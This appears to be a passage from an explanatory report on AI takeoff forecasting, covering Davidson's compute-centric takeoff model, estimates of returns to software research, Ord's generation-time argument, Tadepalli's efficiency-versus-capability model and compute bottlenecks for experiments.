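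It is also harder to forecast when researchers will find a new method than how quickly they will improve known ones. More researchers and faster experiments raise the chance of a discovery in any given year, but nobody knows how many attempts will fail first. AI that speeds up ordinary research threefold may not find a new learning method three times as soon, particularly if the search depends on ideas that are difficult to test or score.

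Existing growth in compute would still affect what happened after a discovery. If Byrnes is right that training a human-level system takes no more than 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 25,000 such training runs. Laboratories could immediately use their data centres to test variants, train larger versions and run many copies. The longer compute had grown before the discovery, the more of the takeoff they could complete without waiting for new chips.

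## What does a model built only from present methods predict?

Davidson's model doesn't rely on an undiscovered learning method of the kind Byrnes expects. It assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained human-level AI with the ideas they had, given enough compute and two to five years to experiment with it. If this assumption holds and the model still produces a fast takeoff, such a takeoff does not require a new kind of AI.

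Davidson's takeoff runs from the 20 per cent mark to full automation of cognitive tasks. About half of the world's output of $100 trillion a year pays for human labour, so AI at the starting point could add roughly $10 trillion a year. The gap is the effective compute between the two points, in orders of magnitude, and

takeoff time = gap / average speed

with the speed in orders of magnitude per year. This leaves out the chips needed to run the AI in every job it could do, but they rarely held back automation in the simulations.

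### How large is the gap?

Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, so Davidson estimated it using evidence from machine learning and biology. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train human-level AI | sets a maximum | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | lowers the maximum | 3 |
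| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Gains from compute within one field | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | about 3 | 2 |
| Longer tasks needed in training | more than 5 | 2 |

His median guess was that human-level AI would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the gap could be at most 11.5 orders of magnitude. (The summary gives this limit as 7.5, apparently by mistake.) He also judged that a model 300 times larger would still be able to do less than 20 per cent of tasks, which reduces the maximum to nine orders of magnitude.

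To estimate how much tasks differ, he used an extrapolation of how GPT models improve on language benchmarks. In that extrapolation, the models solve the easiest benchmark with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. He subtracted one order because newer scaling methods use compute more efficiently, and added two because paid work is more varied than language tests.

Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Studies suggest that a 10 per cent larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points, enough to raise IQ from 45 to 155. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude more, because it also needs ten times the data.

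AI might also become useful for a fifth of the tasks only shortly before it could do whole jobs, because it is difficult to automate just part of a job. For example, an AI that can write a presentation from a detailed plan saves little work if somebody has to produce the plan in a special format. Companies could reorganise the work around the AI, but this usually takes decades.

Davidson reached his best guess of four by judgement rather than by calculating it from the weights. The guess falls to two or three if human-level AI needs 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and rises to five or six if it needs 10<sup>38</sup> or more.

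### The speed without help from AI

Davidson expected investment to grow at its existing pace until AI could automate about 6 per cent of tasks. Companies and governments would then "wake up" to AI's value and spend much more. He calculated spending on the largest training run by multiplying the world's spending on AI compute by the share of that compute used in the run.

| Factor | Growth after the wake-up | Orders of magnitude per year |
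|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute in the largest run | two- to threefold a year, up to a limit | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| World spending on AI compute | doubles every 3 years | 0.1 |
| Operations per dollar | doubles every 3 years, later faster | 0.1 at first |
| Software efficiency | doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

The first row has a range because the rate appears in the summary both as a tripling each year and as continuous growth of 72 per cent a year, which is only a doubling. The total is therefore either 0.65 or 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.7 he reports.

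Hardware improves slowly at first because it depends on all the research done so far. Historically, each doubling of cumulative research spending gave about five doublings of operations per dollar. But if growth in annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 per cent a year, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10 per cent annual growth.

Once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's compute, the total speed falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson assumed that the rising share would cover one order of the gap. The other factors have to cover the remaining three, which takes about eight years (3 / 0.4 = 7.5). If the gap were two orders instead of four, they would have to cover only one, and takeoff would last two to three years.

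### How partial automation feeds back

AI can shorten the crossing by doing some of the research. Suppose it automates a fraction x of the tasks. People can concentrate on the rest and put 1/(1 − x) times as much work into each. If AI matches that output on its own tasks, total research output rises by the same factor. Running many copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, even unlimited copies could raise output by no more than a factor of

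1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup>

Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research output by between two and eight. Automating 20 per cent gives a factor of 1.25 to 1.95.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research early. By the time AI can do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thinks it might already do 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research and make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

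Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, repeats the same calculation at each time step. The effective compute of the largest training run determines how many tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guesses are that AI can do 20 per cent of tasks with a run of 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and all of them with 10<sup>36</sup>. People and AI then improve chips and software, and economic growth funds more compute, so the next run is larger and AI can do more tasks. The model also assumes that ideas become harder to find, so each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

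The model accounts for more bottlenecks than the simple calculation, so without automation the crossing takes 12 years instead of eight. Automation reduces this to five years.

Most of the speed-up in software progress comes in the last two years before full automation. Across the simulations, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away and ten weeks when it is one year away.

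### How much comes from the trend?

The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives a shorter version of the argument. The first two rows below show its estimates in orders of magnitude per year. The third row combines the slower growth in spending with the old rates for hardware and software to show what would happen if AI did not help. The last column assumes a gap of four orders of magnitude.

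| | Spending | Hardware | Software | Total | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Crossing the gap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Crossing the gap without help from AI | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a saving of only one year in four, which understates the effect of the feedback because spending grows more slowly during the crossing. The fairer comparison is between five years without help from AI and three with it.

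In the full model, the feedback saves seven of the 12 years, mainly because the underlying trend is much slower than in the slides. The slides use the measured rate of software progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In the full model, Davidson assumed that algorithms for human-level AI would improve at only about a third of that rate. He took this cautious assumption from *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which included no feedback. At the growth rates in *Bio Anchors*, four orders of magnitude would take 11 to 15 years.

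Without feedback, the same gap therefore takes four to 15 years to cross, depending on which growth rates one extends. Feedback shortens this time by a factor of about 1.6 in the slides and 2.4 in the full model, so the choice of growth rates matters at least as much. With the full model's cautious inputs, a takeoff is fast only if AI speeds up research, whereas the rates measured in the 2010s almost produce a fast takeoff without that feedback.

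### The central estimate and its range

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. He discarded draws which implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortened the median takeoff from five years to about four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

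| Length of takeoff in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP for human-level AI at the median | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP at the median | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own estimate | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

All these figures apply only if full automation arrives before 2100. His own range is wider than the simulated one because he allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for practical delays that the model omits.

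The compute needed to train human-level AI affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. A low requirement limits the size of the gap. It also means that AI reaches the 20 per cent mark while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by using more chips. The size of the gap has the second-largest effect, followed by the penalty for many researchers working in parallel and the returns to software research.

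### Counterintuitive results

If the compute needed for human-level AI stays fixed, a smaller gap makes takeoff faster but delays human-level AI. AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks then needs more compute, so it arrives later and has less time to help with research. Davidson reports in his post that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three.

The model shows this only when everything else stays the same, though he presents it as a finding about the world. If AI is hard to fit into existing ways of working, for example, takeoff will be slower and AI will also contribute less to research. Human-level AI could then come later, even though takeoff is slow.

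Another odd result is that raising the model's compute requirement for the hardest tasks can lower its requirement for the easiest ones. The code calculates the compute needed for 5 per cent of tasks from the requirement for all tasks and the size of the gap. With the best guesses, the answer is about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP. If someone raises their estimate for the hardest tasks from 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> FLOP but still thinks that 20 per cent of tasks need 10<sup>32</sup>, the requirement for 5 per cent falls to 10<sup>29.5</sup>, and the wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

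This is somewhat reasonable, because tasks that differ widely in difficulty above the 20 per cent mark may also differ widely below it. But it is an assumption about the world that few users of the model would notice, and it affects the dates it predicts.

### One scale for every ability

Effective compute puts all AI systems on a single scale, yet AI surpassed people at chess decades before it could write a usable essay. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of the model, therefore argues that much of the evidence for the gap measures the wrong thing, because the gap should run from the easiest paid task for AI to the hardest. The amount of compute that separates a weak Go player from a champion is weak evidence of the size of that gap.

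The reviewer also objects to weighing the smaller estimates against the larger ones. Brain size and IQ can show that the gap is at least one or two orders of magnitude, but if other evidence shows that it is at least four, the smaller minimum gives no further information. The minimums might even need to be added together. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and tasks that require reinforcement learning add another four, the full range is eight. Crossing that range would take about six years at the slides' rate of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

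Davidson accepts in the post that the evidence from brains ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, and this unevenness is his main reason for giving a 40 per cent chance to a takeoff of more than five years. He also built a version of the model in which ability is one-dimensional. It predicts a takeoff of six months to two years, but he discounts it because it leaves out this unevenness. He still gives the brain evidence some weight in the main estimate, so the reviewer's objection to combining the figures stands.

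The reviewer nevertheless expected a faster takeoff than Davidson did. The reviewer thought a new trick, such as a better way of making models reason in steps, might "just [push] us rapidly over the finish line". The takeoff model cannot represent such a trick. Davidson put the probability of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6 per cent. The reviewer was partly right, as reasoning models later steepened the trend on several measures but did not take AI over the finish line.

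### Delays that the model omits

In the model, AI takes over a task as soon as doing so is profitable, and the people it replaces move to other tasks at once. Davidson partly allowed for delays by defining "readily" to give organisations up to a year to adapt, and by choosing a smaller gap. According to the reviewer, a smaller gap is a poor substitute for modelling the delays. Research can speed up without limit only if the delay between inventing a better AI and using it shrinks towards zero, and nothing in the model explains why it would.

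Davidson argues that delays should be short where they matter most, because AI companies can use their own models in research without persuading customers or waiting for regulators. To allow for the time needed to gather data, put AI to work and move people between jobs, he made his final estimate about 30 per cent longer than the simulated one. He expects far longer delays elsewhere. If people keep control of AI, he thinks its use might take around ten years to spread from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, compared with about three years for its abilities to grow over the same range.

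*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) adds several reasons to expect later dates. The supply of good training data may not keep up, because AI-written text is filling the web and copyright suits may put some collections off limits. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might cause a 20-month delay. Davidson acknowledges that his model leaves out training data, which could make takeoff slower or faster depending on how quickly developers can produce more.

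The model penalises parallel work by raising research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling the effort gives 2<sup>0.7</sup> = 1.6 times as much progress. The review also argues for a harsher penalty because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's secret work. At a power of 0.1, doubling the effort adds only 7 per cent to progress, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045. One commenter objected that many industries have secretive rivals. He also pointed out that doubling each researcher's speed with an AI assistant is not the same as doubling the number of researchers, so the penalty should not apply to it in full.

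Most of these obstacles would delay human-level AI without necessarily lengthening the takeoff. The parallel-work penalty is an exception, because it weakens the feedback.

### What events have overtaken

The reviewer wanted predictions that could be checked by about 2027. Several inputs already look wrong.

AI investment surged much earlier than the model assumed. In the model, the surge comes once AI can do work worth about $3 trillion. Investment was in the tens of billions of dollars a year in 2023, but by 2026 the largest data-centre owners alone planned to invest nearly $700 billion, although AI companies' revenue was still far below $3 trillion. Revenue understates the value of the work AI could readily do, but may not understate it by enough to account for the difference.

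Early spending on large training runs also leaves less room for later growth. In 2023, Davidson thought the largest run's share of world compute could rise by three or four orders of magnitude, but that the room for such a rise would shrink to one or two orders by 2030. His scenarios with takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on such a rise. A large laboratory that moved most of its own compute into one run would now increase that run's compute only about tenfold.

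Software has probably improved faster than he assumed. The usual estimate is that its efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles in less than eight months rather than the 2.2 years he used. With this rate, his simple calculation gives progress of about 0.74 orders of magnitude a year after the share reaches its limit, up from 0.4. Crossing the gap then takes about four years instead of eight, even without help from AI. The estimate is uncertain, and part of the gain may depend on growing compute, so four years is nearer the optimistic end.

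Davidson foresaw that models might make up for smaller training runs by using more compute on each answer. He estimated that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and that including it made his best-guess date about five years earlier. The reviewer found this option switched off and urged him to turn it on. Reasoning models now routinely use more compute on each answer.

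The requirement of 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP has not been tested. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year for five years, matching it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. That is three orders of magnitude short of Davidson's 20 per cent mark. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, AI reaches that mark in early 2028 and full automation in mid-2031, even without feedback. The median of his simulations was 2043. But the 2031 date depends on compute and algorithms both improving at their current rates into the 2030s, when growth in compute will probably have slowed.

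### A later model in which investors look ahead

Davidson chose the growth of investment by hand. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, instead calculates how much investment is worthwhile. It compares the benefit of consuming more now with the future output that chips, research and other capital would bring, and it includes a cost for changing investment rapidly.

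GATE therefore doesn't have to assume that investment speeds up once automation reaches a fixed level. Investors can put money in before AI earns much because they expect it to earn more later. This fits the spending of 2025 and 2026 better than Davidson's rule does. But investors in the basic version know what AI will be worth, while real investors have to guess, so the model can predict far more spending than anyone would risk.

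Like Davidson's framework, GATE makes the share of tasks that AI can do depend on effective compute. It better explains why companies pay for larger training runs, but it has the same difficulty with abilities that no amount of compute would produce.

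## When does AI research done by AI turn steady growth into acceleration?

In Davidson's model, AI's help with research cuts the takeoff from 12 years to five. AI could also speed up research so much that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner. Progress would then keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

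*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this self-sustaining acceleration and distinguishes it from an ordinary feedback loop. Most technologies have ordinary loops, as when better computer chips help engineers design the next generation. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which AI's abilities reach infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues' definition, years of progress in months, is much easier to meet.

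### How the loop works

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a lab can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years to develop and manufacture. AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as capable as an expert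 would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of this capacity for customers.

When AI systems do AI research, better software increases the number of researchers without requiring more chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to run a system of the same ability, the same data centre can run twice as many copies.

Diminishing returns weaken the feedback loop, because researchers can find each idea only once and later gains take more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

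### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency and R the total research effort so far. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles, so

S = aR<sup>r</sup>

where a is a constant. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The effort added each year is then proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers:

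dR/dt = bS

S grows r times as fast as R in percentage terms, and R grows at the rate bS/R. The growth rate of S is therefore rbS/R. Since R is proportional to S<sup>1/r</sup>, this growth rate is proportional to

S<sup>1 − 1/r</sup>

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so progress accelerates as software improves. If r equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is less than 1, it slows down.

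If r = 1.5, doubling software efficiency (S) requires 2<sup>1/1.5</sup> = 1.59 times as much total effort as before. Each doubling therefore needs 1.59 times as much new effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to supply it. As a result, each doubling takes 1.59/2 = 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the pace rises by a factor of 1.26 each time. After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times as efficient and the pace is ten times its starting value. The ten doublings together take 4.4 times as long as the first.

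The table shows how much depends on r if the first doubling takes four and a half months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 9 years | 0.18× |
| 1 | 1× | 3.8 years | 1× |
| 1.25 | 0.87× | 2.2 years | 4× |
| 1.5 | 0.79× | 1.6 years | 10× |
| 1.9 | 0.72× | 1.3 years | 27× |

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They use a somewhat lower r of 1.39 but reach the tenfold pace sooner because of a second number, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. In their model, the growth rate is proportional to S raised to the power λ(1 − 1/r). The derivation above assumes that λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

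Their λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If r stays the same, the pace takes 23 months to increase tenfold with λ = 1, and 32 months with λ = 0.7, Davidson's penalty for parallel work.

The time needed to reach a tenfold pace also depends on how fast software is improving at the start. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, or grows about sixfold a year. At the more usual estimate of threefold a year, their 17 months become 29, and also setting λ = 0.7 raises the time to four and a half years. The same r can therefore produce a tenfold pace in anywhere from one and a half to four and a half years.

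### What is the value of r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. If cumulative research effort doubles twice while software efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5. To estimate it, they compared growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort, with existing estimates of how fast software had improved.

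Other researchers have tried similar methods. Eth and Davidson compared several areas of AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Houlden looked at computer vision in a second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli combined the falling cost of running language models with estimates of training efficiency.

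| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
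| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but most ranges extend below it. Davidson's 2023 model used a value of 1.25. These estimates make acceleration plausible but don't show that it would happen.

The data are also weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that a wider count including academic research might show slower growth in effort, which would raise r. For output, they had only average rates of software progress and had to assume that these stayed constant.

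Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute after the release of ChatGPT. In continuous growth rates, staff grew by about 0.85 a year, compute by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, its approximate share of research spending. Effort therefore grew by 1.15 a year, which makes r about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. Their papers-based estimate for the same field is almost twice as high. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall below 1 after a further correction for limited experimental compute, the constraint that Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

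Another reason the estimates may be too high, according to Chan and colleagues, is that they all come from years when compute grew rapidly. Some software gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, so the same research effort might yield less if compute grew slowly. But most of the estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, so they may instead be too low.

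It is also unclear whether the formula still works at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. But some experiments can't begin until others finish.

### How fast and how far?

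Even if r is above 1, the acceleration must end as software approaches its limits. It would be brief if software had little room left to improve, but might bring decades' worth of progress if that room were very large. Davidson and Houlden therefore combined r with two other uncertain inputs: how much full automation would initially speed up research, and how far software was from its limits.

They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They compare this with recent progress, which came from compute and software together, so software alone would have to match what both used to achieve.

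In the example with r = 1.5, the speed-up depends on how far efficiency can rise before it reaches its limit. If it can rise only a thousandfold, the last 12 months before the limit contain about eight doublings, or three years of software progress at the starting pace. If it can rise a millionfold, they contain about 17 doublings, or six and a half years. By Davidson and Houlden's stricter comparison, with compute growing fivefold a year, these gains equal roughly one and a half and three and a half years of progress. With this r, compressing three years into one by the stricter comparison requires room for efficiency to rise about 170,000-fold.

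Nobody can measure how much room software has to improve. The Forethought estimate came from asking people how software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and by how much. In a reply to a comment on the report, Davidson called the results especially speculative. He agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable and would put more probability on the most dramatic explosions.

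### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the example with r = 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 22 months, less than five times the length of the first. Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Economists treat the infinite value as a sign that the model leaves out some limit that will take effect before that date.

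*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the model also leaves out delays. The model lets every small improvement contribute to research at once, but a laboratory has to develop, train and test a new system first. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time".

Suppose that round n takes a time T<sub>n</sub> and raises ability by ΔA<sub>n</sub>. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if

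T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … is finite, and ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … is infinite.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and researchers running on those computers then need one year, half a year and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the rounds of improvement take one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so ability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds. The same is true if no round can be shorter than some fixed minimum, even one second.

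Growth can still be faster than exponential. Ord's simplest continuous example is

dA/dt = A log A

which makes ability grow as an exponential of an exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. In models without delays, such growth occurs only for a narrow set of formulas. When each round takes a fixed time, it is the normal result whenever each gain is more than proportional to the ability already reached.

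By the third doubling, software in the example doubles in less than three months. If better AI can join the research only once every three months, a thousandfold gain takes about 28 months instead of 20. With this delay, software no longer reaches an infinite value, but its growth rate keeps rising.

Chan and colleagues report that training a model from scratch can take three months or longer, but companies can also keep improving an existing model through post-training. More efficient methods could also shorten the training runs. Ord doubts that the shortest self-improvement loops could sustain an intelligence explosion on their own. For example, an AI that repeatedly rewrites the tools around it can finish a round in seconds, but it will probably run out of useful changes unless the underlying model improves too.

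He therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would first accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, then hold at a very high but constant rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached other limits.

Ord's objection counts much more against predictions of an infinite value than against predictions of a fast takeoff. He grants that AI could make research ten times as fast, producing a decade of progress every year, without any further acceleration. His objection also implies that an explosion would be harder to detect. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, it would be accelerating, but nobody could infer from this that it was heading for a vertical asymptote.

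### More copies or more abilities?

The usual formula treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

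Efficiency is not enough by itself, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest, as in Davidson's model. With Tadepalli's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, unlimited copies can multiply research output by no more than

1/(1 − x)<sup>2.6</sup>

where x is the share of the research that AI can do. Davidson's exponent was 3. Capability is not enough either. An AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient only spreads the same chips over more work.

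Progress accelerates in this model only if both kinds of returns are above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and found that each year AI had become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the staff of leading laboratories had grown about 2.4-fold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which give returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so for capability he used METR's time horizons. He assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then used the lengths of METR's own test tasks to estimate how much work remains. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research that people still have to do. He attributed just under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability,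 far above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Efficiency was sufficient in 56 per cent, capability in 85 per cent and both in 49 per cent. He warns that the last figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is more informative. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

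The capability estimate is probably too favourable. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and an AI that can write a program that would take a skilled person two days may still be unable to choose a good research question, even if that would take the person no longer. In this model, an AI that chose better questions than any person would count only as more efficient. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

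The efficiency estimate depends on the same disputed rate of algorithmic progress as the rest of the debate. If efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues assume, returns rise to about 2.1. If we count only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, returns fall to about 0.1. A high rate makes an explosion more likely and its initial pace faster, so an error in the rate distorts the forecasts of both.

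### What happens if r is below 1?

The threshold of 1 applies only if the stock of chips is fixed. If companies keep adding chips to run AI researchers, then under the formula software efficiency keeps growing even when r is below 1, and its growth rate approaches a constant r/(1 − r) times that of compute. Software eventually grows as fast as compute if r is 0.5, and four times as fast if r is 0.8. In the second case, even a 1.5-fold annual increase in compute would eventually improve software about fivefold a year (1.5<sup>4</sup> = 5.1).

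That is faster than the usual estimate of today's rate, though the growth rate stops rising once it reaches that level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on a similar effect. It says that the world's total research effort is growing by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Total effort should therefore grow much faster once AI contributes an amount of research comparable to people's, even without a self-sustaining software loop.

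AI could also improve the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek, treats AI as one part of a wider network of technologies that improve each other. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This is not a prediction that automation will be that fast. The hardware loop would be slower to start because new chips take so long to make.

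### Is automation enough?

These conditions require AI that can do the research people do now at an affordable cost, and software research that remains about as productive as it has been. None of them requires a new kind of computer or a brain-like learning method. In Tadepalli's model, AI never has to do all of the research, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking fast enough.

But those past returns include gains from major new ideas such as the transformer, so AI would have to keep finding such ideas, not just do today's research more cheaply.

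Current AI systems also cannot do everything researchers do. GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can solve, though they may take days. If AI stopped improving once it could do 90 per cent of research tasks, research output could rise at most about 370-fold under Tadepalli's formula. After adjusting for duplicated work (λ = 0.7), progress would be up to 60 times as fast. It would then slow as ideas became harder to find, but years of progress could happen in months before that.

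It is even less certain what all this extra research would produce. Ord points out that the standard models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He adds that abilities a computer cannot easily score might stop improving, however much effective compute AI has. Automation with present methods could therefore accelerate AI research without producing AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work.

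## Could a shortage of compute for experiments prevent the acceleration?

The condition that r must exceed 1 leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. To find out whether a change helps, they train one model with it and one without it. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. Progress would then depend on how fast the laboratory's compute grew, however many researchers it could run.

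The AIs doing the research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For compute and researchers, σ is the number of times compute per researcher doubles when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Suppose the price halves for two laboratories. At the first, researchers can work out on paper which designs will fail or test every design. Testing is now cheaper, so they test more and use four times as much compute per researcher, which is two doublings, so σ is 2. At the second, every idea needs one test of a fixed size, so compute per researcher stays the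 same and σ is 0.

Now suppose that both get a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. The second laboratory has a hundred times as many ideas and can test no more of them than before. The first can use the extra labour to choose its tests better. The standard formula for research effort F with compute K and labour L is

F = (γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

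and γ is the weight of compute. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 6× | 32× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46× | 30× | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort above a fixed ceiling. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates the objection with the value in the third row, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

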